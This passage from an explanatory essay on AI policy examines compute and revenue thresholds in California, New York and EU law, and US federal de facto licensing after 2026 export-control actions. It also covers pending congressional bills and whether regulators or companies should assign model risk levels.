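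The count becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and finds that it can help novices make a biological weapon. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. The table shows how much computation another developer would later need to train an equally dangerous model.

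| Years later | Operations needed | Above the California and New York line (10<sup>26</sup>)? | Above the EU line (10<sup>25</sup>)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |

After one year, the new model falls outside both state laws, although it can do the same harm. After three years, it also falls outside the EU's presumption. The Commission could still designate it, but by then the best models would be much stronger, so it might be hard to argue that this one matched them. California's legislature anticipated this problem, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

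The count of training computation also leaves out computation spent when people use a model. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. Its training computation is the same after one attempt or 50. The EU Code directs signatories to consider the computing power available when a model is used, but only for models the Code already covers.

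Revenue is an even weaker substitute for capability. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could train a model with well over 10<sup>26</sup> operations without having to publish a framework in California. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would partly close this gap by counting research spending as well as revenue.

Moving the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Raising it to keep up with the best models would exempt older ones that are as dangerous as before, while lowering it to catch efficient models would also catch many harmless ones. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they acknowledged in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is becoming outdated. The Commission can amend the figure, but it was still in the Act in July 2026.

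Training computation works best for deciding which developers must test their models. If a harmless model is flagged, its developer has to do some testing and can then show that the model is harmless. The EU's rebuttable presumption is close to this approach. The state laws have no equivalent, though they require less of developers. None of these laws has a good way to find a dangerous model that was trained with little computation.

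### Federal practice in the United States

The federal government has acted more forcefully than the states, but with less legal basis. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

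That description seems fair, because companies can hardly treat a request as voluntary when they have just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Under a licensing system, however, applicants normally know what they need to show. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding details in early November, so outsiders can't check whether the government treats equally capable models alike.

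Congress is considering three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would use that power:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
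- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would go beyond disclosure. A regulator that can block a dangerous model has to decide what makes a model dangerous, a decision the state laws leave to the company.

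### Who should assign the level

The best reason to let a public body assign the level is that companies have a stake in how their own systems are rated. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, but another company under more financial pressure might not have. A public body could also apply one scale to every developer, so "critical" would mean the same thing at Google and OpenAI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants common risk tiers partly for this reason. A public body can also bind a careless company, which addresses Anthropic's complaint that a developer gains little by stopping alone.

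In its work on Astra, the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned attacks that OpenAI's own test had not found, which is some evidence that governments can do the technical work.

Most regulators are much less prepared. New York's oversight office, for example, made its first full-time hire in September 2026, less than four months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state has since started to add capacity. In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), and the state launched a research institute to test powerful AI systems (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026).

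A related difficulty is that regulators may have little time to assess a model. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after it first suspected that the model was Critical. A regulator would have had to finish its own assessment in that time or delay the release. A delay might be worthwhile for a model like Astra, but delaying every minor update would be burdensome.

Legal definitions are also slow to change. If Anthropic's threshold for automated research had been in a statute, lawmakers would have had to amend it twice in 2026 to keep up with the company's rewording. A regulator with power to write rules could move faster, though not as fast as a company.

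Regulators have their own incentives to misclassify models. A company loses money if it rates a model too high, but an official is more likely to be blamed for rating one too low. Officials may therefore be too cautious, leaving people without models that would have benefited them. A government might also misclassify models to favour some companies or punish others, which is hard to rule out when the criteria are secret, as they are in the current federal framework.

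These objections are strongest against a regulator that assigns every level from the start, and weaker against one that sets minimum thresholds, repeats some of a company's tests and can raise a level it considers too low. The company would still do most of the work, but it could no longer settle doubtful cases in its own favour. The EU's power to designate models is a limited version of this approach, and New York's bill on minimum standards would be a step towards it. The company could challenge a decision only if the regulator published its criteria and gave reasons.
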